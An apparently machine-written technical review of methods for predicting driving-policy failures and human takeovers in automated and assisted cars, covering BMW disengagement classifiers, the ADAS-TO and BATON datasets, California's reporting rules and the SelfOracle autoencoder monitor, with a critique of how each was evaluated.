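The weight α sets how strongly the robot steers towards its goal, and was zero in the tests because the pavements had no junctions. The planner uses the scores to work out a low-cost sequence of commands, carries out only the first, and then repeats the process with a new image. During training, half of each batch came from sequences that ended in a disengagement, so the estimated probabilities are probably too high for ordinary driving. This matters less here than it would for an alarm, because the planner only compares sequences with each other.

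On 2.3 km of new pavement, the robot averaged 87.5 metres between disengagements. A network trained to imitate the driving in the same data averaged 13.4 metres, and a reinforcement-learning method averaged 2 metres. In another test, the robot averaged 101 metres per disengagement on a new 1.3 km stretch, then 218 metres on the same stretch after further training on data from the first run. Some of this improvement may be specific to those pavements.

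This is good evidence that disengagement records can teach a network which actions lead to trouble, because the robot acted on the predictions and went further. But the problem is much easier than driving a car. The robot moved at about 3 km/h, and the person had three clear reasons to intervene, so the labels were consistent. The robot also failed so often that it produced nearly 2,000 examples in six hours, which would take a car fleet months.

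### Kuhn's classifiers for BMW's test fleet

Kuhn's thesis brings together studies published from 2020 onwards and tests the idea on full-size automated cars. The cars ran BMW's prototype software for six months on city streets and motorways near Munich, by day and night and in rain, snow and fog. Kuhn's dataset contains 2,549 failure sequences and an equal number of randomly chosen uneventful ones. Each sequence lasts 10 seconds, with data arriving ten times a second, and together they cover about 14 hours of driving. He used 80% of the sequences for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing.

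All three of his classifiers treat the car as a black box. They take the last 3 seconds of data and output the probability that the sequence ends in a disengagement. The state classifier is a small recurrent network, which processes measurements in order and carries information forward from one to the next. It uses five measurements of the car's motion: speed, steering angle, forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and turning rate. An input length of 3 seconds worked best of those Kuhn tried. Removing any one of the five measurements lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points.

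The image classifier has to detect movement without processing 30 full video frames. Kuhn converts four frames, taken one second apart, to greyscale and subtracts each from the next:

{ I(t) − I(t−1), I(t−1) − I(t−2), I(t−2) − I(t−3) }

The three differences become the red, green and blue channels of one image. Anything that stays the same largely disappears, while a car cutting in stands out. The image goes into ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network already trained on more than a million everyday photographs. Kuhn retrained only its last 10 layers because there were too few disengagements to train all 50.

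The trajectory classifier takes the policy's plans as input. The BMW software planned the next 3 seconds as 30 points, ten times a second. On an uneventful drive, each plan mostly continues the one before. In one of Kuhn's failure examples, the car repeatedly plans a lane change to the left but never makes it, and its plans bend more and more sharply until the safety driver takes over. Such inconsistency can appear in the plans while the car is still driving straight ahead. Some of the original recordings contained no plans, so Kuhn added another month of driving, which gave 2,624 disengagements. The results below come from this larger set.

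Late fusion means that each classifier makes its own prediction before the system combines them. Here the combination is a plain average:

P = ( P_state + P_image + P_trajectory ) / 3

Kuhn also tried learning a weight for each classifier, but this did not significantly improve the results. A moving average over the last 3 seconds then smooths the output.

| Classifier | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
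| State | 78.8% | 0.852 |
| Planned trajectory | 79.6% | 0.872 |
| Image | 85.1% | 0.915 |
| State and trajectory | 81.1% | 0.883 |
| State and image | 88.2% | 0.953 |
| Image and trajectory | 88.8% | 0.956 |
| All three | 89.1% | 0.956 |

The images contribute most. Adding the car's motion to images and plans raises accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, or fewer than two of the roughly 520 test sequences. The trajectory classifier does better than the state classifier when the disengagement is more than 3 seconds away. In the last 3 seconds, the state classifier does better because the problem is by then visible in the car's motion.

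Seven seconds before a disengagement, the fused classifier caught more than 86% of failures, with a false-alarm rate below 15%. Seven seconds is the earliest point the test could measure, since the sequences are 10 seconds long and the first prediction needs 3 seconds of data. The test doesn't show the delay that averaging causes, because each sequence starts with no earlier predictions to keep the average low. In a car that had been driving normally, an alarm for sudden trouble would come about a second and a half later.

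### What the BMW classifiers learned

An accuracy of 86% seven seconds ahead is surprisingly high, because a car travelling at 50 km/h is then still almost 100 metres from where the disengagement will happen. Kuhn notes that some disengagements have effectively random causes, such as a pedestrian suddenly appearing, and that in these cases the surroundings can show at most that such an event is likely there. When the classifier is right that early, it must often be recognising a difficult kind of place or traffic rather than a specific mistake.

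The fused classifier's accuracy stays close to its 89% average throughout, which fits this explanation. If it mainly detected mistakes as they developed, accuracy should be low seven seconds before a disengagement and climb steeply from there. Running the classifier on driving from 30 or 60 seconds before each disengagement would help test this. If the scores were just as high there, the classifier would be identifying difficult areas, and its alarms would be little help in predicting when a failure was coming. Kuhn's data can't be used for this test because they go back only 10 seconds.

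The state classifier relies heavily on speed. BMW's cars drove more slowly before disengagements than in uneventful driving. In uneventful sequences, the car was travelling only about half as fast when the classifier was wrong as when it was right. Before failures that the classifier missed, the car was travelling more than 50% faster than before those it caught. So the classifier tends to raise false alarms in slow traffic and to miss failures at higher speeds, where a crash would do more harm. It also makes many of its errors on left turns, which in Germany often cross oncoming traffic. The five measurements show that the car is turning but not whether the gap in that traffic is long enough.

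Kuhn also built a simpler model for comparison that relies only on such cues. It uses the length of a single plan and how much the plan bends, and reaches an AUROC of 0.719. Because every plan covers 3 seconds, its length is effectively the planned speed. The plans averaged 34.2 metres in uneventful driving and 30.9 metres before disengagements, or about 41 and 37 km/h. The difference is small, so the classifiers are unlikely to be merely distinguishing motorways from towns, though they could still be distinguishing junctions from open streets.

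If the uneventful sequences are chosen at random, a classifier can score well just by recognizing difficult driving situations. Most moments of driving are easy, so they differ from the moments before a disengagement in speed, road layout and traffic, regardless of what the policy is doing. A stricter test would pair each disengagement with an uneventful pass through the same junction at a similar speed. To score well, the classifier would then have to detect what else was different when the policy failed.

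The choice of sequences also affects Kuhn's comparison with earlier methods. On the BMW data, Fridman and colleagues' disagreement method reached an AUROC of 0.578, a method based on the uncertainty of five steering networks reached 0.635, and the image classifier reached 0.917. Kuhn concludes that recorded failures are worth collecting, and the gap is large enough to make that plausible. But the two older methods weren't trained on which sequences ended in a disengagement, so they couldn't learn that slow driving near traffic lights usually belonged to the failures. The gap may therefore partly reflect how easy the two sets of sequences are to tell apart.

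Kuhn reports an 80/10/10 split of the data but doesn't say whether he kept drives, routes or vehicles separate. If test cars passed the same roadworks every day and often disengaged there, some of those disengagements could be in the training data and others in the test data. A large image network could then recognise the place. This is a real risk because the hundreds of thousands of training samples are overlapping 3-second pieces of only about 4,200 sequences. Kuhn published maps of where the networks focused in four example images. In one of them, some of the networks focused partly on a construction crane, which is a sensible warning of roadworks but also a landmark.

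Braking is another possible shortcut. In Kuhn's averages, the cars began to slow about 6 seconds before the disengagement and braked hardest at the moment it happened. The state classifier's accuracy rises over the last 3 seconds, just as speed falls noticeably, so it is partly detecting that the car or safety driver is already responding. Braking can't explain the result at seven seconds, which uses data from 10 to 7 seconds before the disengagement, before the average car began to brake. But it makes the late predictions less valuable, because the most dangerous failures are those in which the policy fails to detect the problem and keeps its speed.

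Kuhn also combined automatic and manual disengagements and gave no separate results. If the classifier mostly catches cases where the car's own checks are about to trigger, it adds warning time but few new detections. It would be much more useful in a car without a safety driver if it catches the cases that only the safety driver noticed. Kuhn recommends separating the two types in future work.

A classifier that recognises places where a given policy tends to fail could still slow the car down or alert the driver early, even if it can't predict on which visits the policy will fail. But half of Kuhn's test sequences were failures. Failures are rare on the road, so nearly all the alarms there would be false.

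### Public work since 2025

Little is public about newer predictors trained on fleet logs. One is Wang and Zhou's 2026 predictor for driver-assistance systems, whose test has some of the controls that Kuhn's lacks. It covers only situations where the car is closing in on the vehicle ahead. The comparison cases come from the same drives, start at similar speeds and have no disengagement nearby. No driver appears in both the training and test data. The main analysis also excludes cases where the driver touched the controls in the 3 seconds before the gap began to close.

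The model is based on looming, the closing speed divided by the distance to the vehicle ahead. A car 20 metres away and closing at 4 metres per second has a looming value of 0.2 per second. Wang and Zhou first worked out how drivers typically brake, using 822 cases in which a driver had just taken over. For each moment of assisted driving, they then simulated what such a driver would have done over the previous second. Excess looming is the amount by which the real car's looming exceeds the simulated car's. Each extra 0.01 per second of excess looming raised the odds of a disengagement in the next quarter of a second by about 20%.

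Wang and Zhou's model predicts disengagements only modestly well. In 1,887 closing episodes, 308 of which ended in a disengagement, it reached an AUROC of 0.765, compared with 0.756 without excess looming. It also predicts only a quarter of a second ahead, which is too short for anyone to react. These figures aren't directly comparable with Kuhn's 0.956, because Wang and Zhou's model uses no camera images and covers many makes of car. Still, they show that disengagements remain partly predictable when the comparison cases start at similar speeds, and they give a reason to expect lower scores than Kuhn's under such controls.

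Other recent work uses disengagements for different purposes. *DRARL* uses cases from road tests in Beijing and Guangzhou, such as a cyclist or pedestrian rushing across the road, to improve the driving policy. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025), a study of cars that humans drive remotely, notes that research on automated vehicles often focuses on the frequency, contributing conditions and technical causes of disengagements.

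The data that developers must disclose suit reliability research better than prediction. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) describes a dataset of disengagement dates and distances driven, built from California's records for Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox. Researchers can use it to estimate how often a fleet disengages and whether the rate is falling. To train a failure predictor, they would also need the camera images, motion data and plans from the seconds before each disengagement, which Kuhn observes that developers don't usually publish.

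Wang and Zhou's dataset is a partial alternative. It has 16,446 clips from 364 drivers, each with video and vehicle data from 10 seconds before a disengagement to 10 seconds after. The warning time is the same as in Kuhn's sequences, so other researchers could try his method on this dataset, with separate drivers for training and testing. They would also need matching clips of uneventful driving, because every clip contains a disengagement. About two-thirds of the clips come from carmakers' own assistance systems, and in every clip the driver was responsible for watching the road.

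## Are drivers' takeovers a good record of failure, and can they be foreseen?

Takeovers are attractive training data because drivers label the recordings by driving. In *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, a Technical University of Munich press release about the BMW work, Kuhn says that every potentially critical situation on a test drive becomes a new training example. But a takeover records a person's decision, so a model trained on takeovers can predict failures only to the extent that people take over when the policy is failing and let it drive when it isn't.

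### Why people take over, and why they sometimes don't

In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) had 17 Porsche employees each commute for a week in a car with a production system that controlled its speed but not its steering. After each intervention, the drivers recorded a voice note explaining why they had intervened. They intervened 3,335 times in 93 hours, or about once every 1.7 minutes. The shares below give each driver equal weight.

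| Reason for intervening | Share | Most common case |
|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | 53.7% | Choosing a different speed on a straight road |
| Traffic outside the system's intended use | 27.7% | Braking to give way |
| Wrong input data | 12.3% | Correcting an error about the vehicle ahead |
| Accidental, unknown or other | 6.0% | – |

Only the 12.3% are clearly errors. The traffic cases are harder to classify, because a system that doesn't respond to a red light may be working as designed, though its driver would still want a warning. The shares won't apply directly to other vehicles, because the drivers used a level 1 system on mostly rural roads and the study counted a change to the set speed as an intervention even if the system stayed on.

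People also differed a lot. Two of the 17 never set a speed above the legal limit, and six accounted for over 80% of the cases in which someone wanted to slow down later than the system did. A model trained on these interventions would partly learn the preferences of individual people.

Takeovers from level 2 systems show a similar pattern. *ADAS-TO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presented the first version of the dataset that Wang and Zhou later analysed. It contained 15,659 clips from 327 drivers in cars from 22 brands. The driver's first action was braking in 39.6% of clips, steering in 25.3% and pressing the accelerator in 13.5%, usually because the car was too slow for the driver. At the median takeover, the car was 16 cm from the centre of its lane. Cars that were closing on a vehicle ahead were typically about 15 seconds from reaching it.

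In the larger version from November 2026, Wang and Zhou classed 60% of the clips as turns, lane changes, or stops at lights and signs. The driver was probably just following a route in most of these. The labels are uncertain, because when the team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, the two sets agreed on 79.4%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.53.

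The opposite error, a failure without a takeover, is harder to find in the logs. Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, looked for such failures by measuring the car's position in its lane. They counted a deviation of more than 0.25 metres as an anomaly and one of more than 0.65 metres as a critical failure, whether or not the system disengaged. When a car drifts half a metre on an empty road, one driver may do nothing while another takes the wheel. A model trained on takeovers then gets opposite labels for the same policy behaviour.

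### What the noise does to a model

Let F mean that the policy is about to fail, T that the driver takes over, and x the situation. Then

P( T | x ) = a(x) × P( F | x ) + b(x) × ( 1 − P( F | x ) )

Here a is the chance that the driver takes over when the policy is about to fail, and b is the chance that the driver takes over when it is not. If a and b were the same in every situation, with a larger than b, the noise would mean that the model needed more data and its probabilities were wrong, but it would still rank situations correctly by risk.

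In practice, b varies greatly from place to place. Suppose that the policy fails on 1% of passes round a bend with worn markings, and drivers catch 80% of those failures. At a motorway exit it fails on only 0.1% of passes, but 30% of drivers take over to leave the motorway. A model trained on takeovers would give the exit a score of about 30% and the bend about 1%, although the policy fails ten times as often at the bend. More data of the same kind would make these scores more precise but would not correct the ranking.

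The noise also distorts testing. Suppose only the 12.3% of Porsche interventions due to wrong input data were real failures. A perfect failure predictor would rank those above all normal driving but score the other interventions much like normal driving. Its AUROC on the full set of interventions would be 0.123 × 1 + 0.877 × 0.5, or about 0.56. Counting the traffic cases as failures too would raise this to 0.70. A model that had learned only the commuters' habits could score higher than the perfect failure predictor.

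Wang and Zhou removed some of this noise by discarding turns, lane changes and planned stops, which left about 40% of the clips. The remaining clips still include takeovers that reflect the driver's preference, because a driver who finds the car's following distance uncomfortable brakes much like one who sees the car failing to slow down.

### California's disengagement reports

California had the same problem when it tried to use disengagements as a public measure of safety. Under the state's 2018 rules, companies testing automated vehicles reported each year how far they had driven in autonomous mode, and when and why that mode had disengaged. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the legal definition of a disengagement, which was a deactivation after the technology detected a failure, or one in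 which safe operation required the test driver to take immediate control. For driverless cars, it was a deactivation required for safety.

Whether safety "required" a takeover is a matter of judgement. If two companies had identical cars, the one with more nervous test drivers or a broader reading of the rule would report more disengagements. The California DMV later described the old rule more broadly than the definition does, as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. The counts also depended on where each company drove, because a car has fewer chances to fail in a mile on a quiet suburban street than in a mile downtown. Companies didn't have to report disengagements for vehicles under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service.

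Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argued in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* against extrapolating the trend in disengagements per mile to support safety claims. The rate can fall because the software has improved, but also because the roads are easier or the test drivers are more relaxed.

California dropped the reports in the rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists three safety measures that companies must report instead, along with the miles they drive. The Assembly's briefing gives the details.

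| Report | What triggers it | Permits covered |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation stops the system from driving reliably | Testing and deployment |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a travel lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, on site or remotely | Testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | In autonomous mode, the car sheds at least 3 metres per second while braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Testing only |

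California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that the old reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The department wanted data on actual performance problems but regarded many disengagements as operational decisions or conservative safety practice.

The old reports still have some value. They gave the public regular data on how often automated driving ended during tests, and reliability researchers built datasets from them. Although Zhao and colleagues warned about safety claims, they considered predictions of disengagements per mile a valuable planning tool.

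The new definition may also leave out the errors that matter most for failure prediction. For example, a car whose sensors and software all work as designed might start to turn into a gap that is too short, so the test driver brakes. The old definition clearly covered this takeover, because safety required it. Under the new one, the company has to decide whether misjudging the gap is a "malfunction or degradation". If the company decides it isn't, the event may go unreported.

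The hard-braking report uses numerical thresholds instead of this kind of judgement, so its counts should be easier to compare. But it can also count good driving, such as braking hard for a child who runs into the road. Immobilisations can also have causes other than bad driving. In 2023, activists stopped driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their hoods.

### What the serious takeovers have in common

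To find the takeovers most likely to be dangerous, the *ADAS-TO* paper selected clips in which the car was less than 3 seconds from hitting the vehicle ahead at their current speeds, or was following it by less than 0.8 seconds. These criteria selected 285 clips, or 1.8% of the dataset. Both require a vehicle ahead, so they would miss a car drifting out of its lane on an empty road.

Wang, Xu and colleagues then gave a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, three frames from each critical clip, taken 5, 3 and 1 seconds before the driver's first action. In 59.3% of cases, the model identified a useful visual cue at least 3 seconds before the takeover. This is encouraging for early warning, but the researchers told the model to look for cues that preceded a critical event and gave it no ordinary clips for comparison, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. A slow truck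 ahead, for example, may look like an obvious cue in hindsight but also appear in thousands of harmless clips.

The November analysis used broader criteria, including hard braking, fast steering and large lane offsets, and covered 749 cases. In 43% the car was closing fast on a vehicle ahead. Sharp curves appeared in 16%, a large or very close vehicle beside the car in 14%, and sudden cut-ins in 11%. Several of the criteria use measurements from after the takeover, so a driver's overreaction could make a mild event count as "critical".

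In 97 of the 323 fast-closing cases, the vehicle ahead was visible in the video but was missing from the logged data, appeared there late, or had inconsistent measurements. These look like perception failures, although Wang and Zhou note that the recordings aren't enough to identify which component was responsible. In 78.5% of the 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead, the minimum time to collision was lower in the 5 seconds after the disengagement than in the 5 seconds before.

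Production lane-keeping systems fail in more regular ways. Wang, Alhuraish and colleagues studied about 280 hours of driving in more than 60 car models and found that the most common factors in failures were faded markings, low contrast between markings and road surface, and sharp curves. On a pale road with white markings, one car drifted 0.4 metres to the right and then 0.8 metres to the left as a large truck passed on that side. On a sharp left-hand bend, a Hyundai Ioniq 5 ended up 1.2 metres to the right of the lane centre. The researchers suspect that safety limits on steering torque, or on how quickly the steering can change, kept the car from turning hard enough.

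Their model of the steering shows why speed matters so much on such bends. At constant speed v, and ignoring changes in the road's banking, the torque has to change at the rate

dT/dt ≈ K × v³ × (change in curvature per metre of road)

where K is a constant for the car. Entering the same bend 20% faster requires the torque to build up 73% faster. If the car's limit is lower than that, it will run wide even if it sees the markings perfectly.

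This kind of failure ought to be foreseeable, since a map gives the bend's shape and the car has data on its speed and steering limits. The researchers also trained classifiers that use road, speed, weather and light conditions to label driving as normal operation, lane deviation or disengagement. They found that the risk of deviation rises markedly on bends with a radius below about 170 metres, and that reliability generally worsens above about 98 km/h. These results identify roads where lane keeping is likely to perform poorly, but not exactly when it will fail.

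### Detecting a takeover and anticipating one

ADAS-TO can't show how many false alarms a predictor would raise, because every clip contains a takeover. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with recordings of whole drives. The benchmark has 162.1 hours of driving from 150 drivers and 99 car models, with video of the road and the driver, vehicle and radar data, and route information. The same research group produced both datasets, but BATON reuses none of ADAS-TO's recordings.

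The benchmark contains 1,793 takeovers, defined as moments when all assistance ended, for whatever reason. Some form of assistance was active for 88.8 hours, so drivers took over about once every 3 minutes of assisted driving. In 96% of the control changes, the openpilot software was steering while the car's own adaptive cruise control managed the speed.

A model receives 5 seconds of data and estimates whether the driver will take over within the next 1, 3 or 5 seconds. Windows start every half second before a takeover and every 2 seconds in uneventful driving. The three horizons give 48,293, 91,255 and 108,534 windows, and the main results use the 3-second horizon. The main split uses 104 drivers for training, 26 for validation and 20 for testing, with no driver in more than one group. Another split tests on car models left out of training. The researchers always removed four automation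 signals that could reveal the answer, such as whether steering assistance was on.

They then set two tests, which separate seeing a takeover from foreseeing one:

- In **onset detection**, the model can see the driver's use of the pedals and steering wheel, including any that comes before the assistance switches off.
- In **anticipation**, the researchers withhold six signals for the pedals and for the driver's force on the wheel. Every window before a takeover must also end at least 1 second before the driver's first detectable action.

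The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve.

| Model and input | Detection | Anticipation |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.120 | 0.035 |
| Decision trees, vehicle signals | 0.479 | 0.056 |
| Decision trees, vehicle signals and driver's posture | 0.514 | 0.070 |
| Neural network, vehicle signals and video | 0.398 | 0.058 |

Scores drop between the columns partly because takeovers make up a smaller share of the anticipation test. The decision trees using vehicle signals fall from four times the base rate, the score expected from guessing, to 1.6 times. The best anticipation score is twice the base rate, so the models pick up a little information before the driver acts.

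The models perform far too poorly for a warning system. At a threshold that gives one false alarm per hour, the best detection model detects 28% of takeovers. The anticipation models predict at most 2%, or two of the 92 takeovers in their test. The test drives last about 16 hours, so those two correct alarms would come with about 16 false ones.

Many of the detection model's early alarms probably detect a person who is already driving. Among the takeovers it catches at one false alarm per hour, the median lead time is 3 seconds, the longest the test allows. But the anticipation test, which uses a 3-second horizon and a 1-second gap, keeps a takeover only if the driver first acted less than about 2 seconds before the disengagement. This rule removed 125 of the 217 test takeovers, so in more than half of them the driver was apparently already using the pedals or wheel more than 2 seconds before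 the assistance ended.

Detection also works mainly on the less serious takeovers. The per-takeover score was 0.72 when only steering assistance ended, but 0.05 when steering and speed assistance ended together.

Wang and colleagues tried several ways to raise the anticipation score. They gave models 30 to 60 seconds of history, added video and posture, and trained one model to imitate another that received the driver's inputs. The resulting scores ranged from 0.033 to 0.070. Shortening the gap before the driver's first action to half a second raised the basic model's score only from 0.056 to 0.067. The best score on the validation drivers, who supplied 160 takeovers, was slightly better at 0.102 against a base rate of 0.039, but the researchers had used those drivers to tune the models.

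Unfamiliar cars and drivers explain little of the difficulty, at least for detection. The decision trees using vehicle signals scored 0.443 on unseen car models, 0.479 on unseen drivers, and 0.532 on later trips by drivers in the training data. The openpilot driving model also predicts its own disengagements, and the researchers recovered those predictions for five test drives. It scored 0.293 on detection, against 0.771 for the decision trees, but the trees had the advantage of using the driver's pedal and steering inputs.

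### Why did BMW's predictor do so much better?

Kuhn's classifiers predicted 86% of disengagements seven seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate below 15%. *BATON* reports almost no useful warning before the driver acts. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams studied different systems and reported different measures.

Class balance, the easiest difference to check, explains only part of the gap between Kuhn's and BATON's results. Half of Kuhn's sequences ended in failure, compared with 3.5% of the windows in the anticipation test. At that lower rate, Kuhn's predictor would have a precision of about 17%. If its precision were no worse at stricter thresholds, its area under the precision-recall curve would be at least 0.15, still more than twice BATON's best.

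The labels also differ. Kuhn counted everything in the ten seconds before a disengagement in BMW's data as failure. In BATON, a window can count as normal if no takeover comes in the 5 seconds after it. A model that recognises a difficult junction seven seconds before a takeover would therefore be scored as correct on BMW's data but as giving a false alarm on BATON's. This difference probably matters a great deal, since Kuhn's classifiers seem to have relied heavily on recognising difficult places and traffic.

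The events differ too. BMW's safety drivers supervised a prototype meant to drive itself on city streets, and they intervened when a situation looked unsafe. Most people in BATON were using steering assistance on everyday trips, and many presumably took over to turn, stop or go faster. The researchers suggest that eye tracking or physiological sensors might help anticipate takeovers. These might improve predictions of what the driver will do, but predicting that someone wants to leave the motorway doesn't help predict a driving failure.

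Better sensors are unlikely to explain BMW's advantage. Kuhn's state classifier did well using only the car's motion, but BATON's models had comparable vehicle data plus radar and a camera facing the driver. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites Kuhn's results as a reason to treat the vehicle's motion as a necessary baseline for any predictor that reads a network's internal values.

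How the models used the camera may matter more. Kuhn retrained part of an image network on the disengagements. BATON's video models used features from a general-purpose network that the researchers did not retrain, and those features may omit details such as a faded line or a distant brake light. Wang and colleagues conclude that the recorded signals contain little information about coming takeovers. Their results fit that conclusion, but training a video network directly on many more takeovers would test it better.

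Leakage may also have helped Kuhn's BMW predictor. The final seconds of its data may contain the driver's first movements, and BATON's detection scores show how much a model can gain from those. Early reactions can't easily explain the predictor's result seven seconds ahead, but repeated routes might explain some of it.

Most likely, BMW's predictor recognised situations in which its prototype often struggled, while BATON's task was to predict when an individual driver would step in. To check this on BMW's logs, researchers would need to exclude everything after the driver's first action, as BATON did, and control for junction and route, which Kuhn's test did not.

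## Can unfamiliar camera images or misplaced attention warn of a crash?

A predictor can be trained on normal driving alone, without records of takeovers, disengagements or crashes. It learns what camera images usually look like, or which parts of the image the driving network usually relies on, and raises an alarm when either differs too much from normal. This can work only if failures tend to begin with something unusual and unusual moments are not mostly harmless.

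Much of the evidence comes from a simulator made by the online school Udacity, in which small neural networks steer a car around closed tracks. The networks only have to keep the car on the road, so the task doesn't involve judging gaps in traffic or predicting what other drivers will do.

### How SelfOracle turns an image into an alarm

Stocco, Calzana, Michael Weiss and Paolo Tonella named their misbehaviour predictor SelfOracle. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each camera image and then rebuilds it. In the version that later studies reused, the compressed form is only two numbers. These can't describe a road scene in any detail, so the autoencoder has to rely on what its training images have in common. As a result, it rebuilds familiar scenes fairly well and unfamiliar ones badly.

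The score is the mean squared error between the image and its reconstruction:

e = ( 1 / WHC ) × Σ ( x − x′ )²

Here x is the value of one pixel in one colour channel, x′ is its reconstructed value, and the sum covers all W × H pixels and C colour channels. If values run from 0 to 1, a value of 0.8 reconstructed as 0.6 adds 0.04 to the sum.

The next step is to choose a threshold that gives an acceptable false-alarm rate in normal driving. Engineers could simply count how many normal images exceed each possible threshold, but high errors are rare in normal driving. Beyond the highest recorded error, the count would suggest that false alarms never happen. SelfOracle instead fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the normal errors. The reasoning is that if each pixel's error follows a bell curve around zero, the sum of the squared errors roughly follows a gamma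 distribution. The threshold θ is the point that leaves the chosen share ε of the curve above it:

θ = F⁻¹( 1 − ε )

F is the share of the curve that lies below a given value.

In the paper's example, the fitted curve has a shape parameter of 15 and a rate parameter of 392, which gives a mean of 15/392, or 0.038, and a standard deviation of √15/392, or 0.010. The threshold is about 0.056 for a 5% false-alarm rate and about 0.065 for 1%.

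The last step averages the most recent scores. Suppose it averages four, and the errors are 0.040, 0.042, 0.070 and 0.041. The third image's error exceeds both thresholds, but the average is 0.048, so there is no alarm. Then heavy rain begins, and the next four errors are 0.058, 0.061, 0.064 and 0.066. Their average is 0.062, which raises an alarm at the 5% setting but not at the 1% setting.

The fitted curve is also a clue to what the score measures. The sum of about 30 independent squared errors would give the curve's shape parameter of 15, but a camera image has thousands of pixels. The pixel errors must therefore rise and fall together, as they would when the light changes across the whole scene.

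### The simulator experiment

SelfOracle's developers tested it with three driving networks: DAVE-2 (Nvidia's design, also known as PilotNet), Epoch and Chauffeur. They trained the networks on 124,638 images from ten laps on each of three tracks, driven in sunshine, and trained SelfOracle on the same driving. The car's top speed was 30 mph.

Each driving network then drove two laps of each track in each of eight conditions, for a total of 72 simulations. The conditions were the original sunshine, rain, snow, fog, a cycle of day and night, and that cycle combined with rain, with snow and with fog. The weather grew stronger and weaker in a 60-second loop. Rain, for example, varied between 100 and 10,000 particles a second.

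The simulator recorded 765 misbehaviours and moved the car back to the track after each one. The results cover 526 of them, presumably because the others followed an earlier misbehaviour too closely for a fair test. The table compares five kinds of autoencoder or similar network with a rival method, DeepRoad, all with the threshold set for 5% false alarms.

| Predictor | AUROC | False-alarm rate in sunshine | Misbehaviours caught | False-alarm rate in altered conditions |
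|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.924 | 4.6% | 77.0% | 11.9% |
| Simple autoencoder, one hidden layer | 0.907 | 5.2% | 72.4% | 10.6% |
| Deep autoencoder | 0.911 | 4.5% | 55.9% | 6.1% |
| Recurrent network that predicts the next image | 0.915 | 0% | 9.8% | 0.7% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.864 | 2.2% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| DeepRoad | 0.799 | 5.4% | 32.7% | 9.7% |

The simplest autoencoder does nearly as well as the best one, so the method doesn't seem to need a sophisticated representation of the road. The recurrent network ranks windows almost as well as the variational autoencoder, with an AUROC of 0.915 against 0.924, but catches only a tenth of the misbehaviours because the threshold set from the gamma distribution was too high. The high threshold also explains why the network raised no false alarms in sunshine, when a rate of 5% was expected. SelfOracle's developers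 regard the false-alarm rates in sunshine as confirmation that the gamma distribution fits, which is reasonable for three of the five networks but not for the recurrent one.

The published version and the 2019 preprint contain the same results but describe them differently. In the preprint, Stocco and his three co-authors wrote that SelfOracle predicts 77% of misbehaviours with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions, but their table shows the 77% at the 5% setting. At the 1% setting, the same autoencoder caught 56%, and the measured false-alarm rate in sunshine was 0.2%. The abstract published in 2020 keeps the 77% and leaves out the 1%.

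Both versions also state that the warning comes "up to six seconds in advance". The 77% is for alarms raised at least 4 seconds before the misbehaviour. The six-second figure comes from a separate test, in which the developers moved the alarm window further back and measured the area under the precision-recall curve. The area hardly fell, but it does not show what share of misbehaviours was caught at six seconds.

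DeepRoad, from 2018, is mainly a tool for generating test images, but it also includes a check for unfamiliar input. The check uses a general-purpose image classifier to extract features of each image's content and style, reduces them to three numbers, and measures how far a new image is from its nearest neighbours among the training images. At about the same false-alarm rate, the check caught fewer than half as many misbehaviours as SelfOracle. It also took about 45 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 3 for SelfOracle.

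The comparison has two weaknesses. DeepRoad's code wasn't available, so SelfOracle's developers wrote their own version from the published description. The method was also so demanding that they could train it on only 3,000 of the images. That was five times as many as DeepRoad's developers had used, but the two methods still didn't learn from the same amount of driving.

### What the injected weather makes easy

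SelfOracle's developers wanted driving networks that could complete several laps in sunshine without a misbehaviour. This sensibly excluded networks that drive badly even in good conditions, but it also meant that almost every misbehaviour in the experiment happened in altered weather or light. The experiment was therefore set up so that part of SelfOracle's assumption, that failures come with unusual images, would hold. On a real road, a policy can also fail on a clear day at a junction like hundreds in its training data.

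The experiment also favours the other half of the assumption, that unusual images mean trouble. In the altered conditions, the networks misbehaved about once every 75 seconds, or a little less than once per weather loop, so an alarm that came on whenever the rain was heavy would often have been followed by a misbehaviour. In ordinary traffic, though, thousands of cars drive through heavy rain without leaving the road.

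The weather also changed gradually. Even if the rain took only half of the 60-second loop to go from its weakest to its strongest, it changed by no more than a fifth of its range in six seconds. An image from six seconds before a crash therefore looked much like one from just before it. This supports the developers' suspicion about why SelfOracle's results hardly depended on the warning time. Low sun at the end of a tunnel or spray from a passing lorry appears without such a build-up.

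A useful test would compare SelfOracle with a predictor given only the simulator's settings for rain, snow, fog and light. If that predictor did as well, the autoencoder would in effect only be detecting weather and light conditions. DeepRoad can't serve as this baseline because it also detects unfamiliar images.

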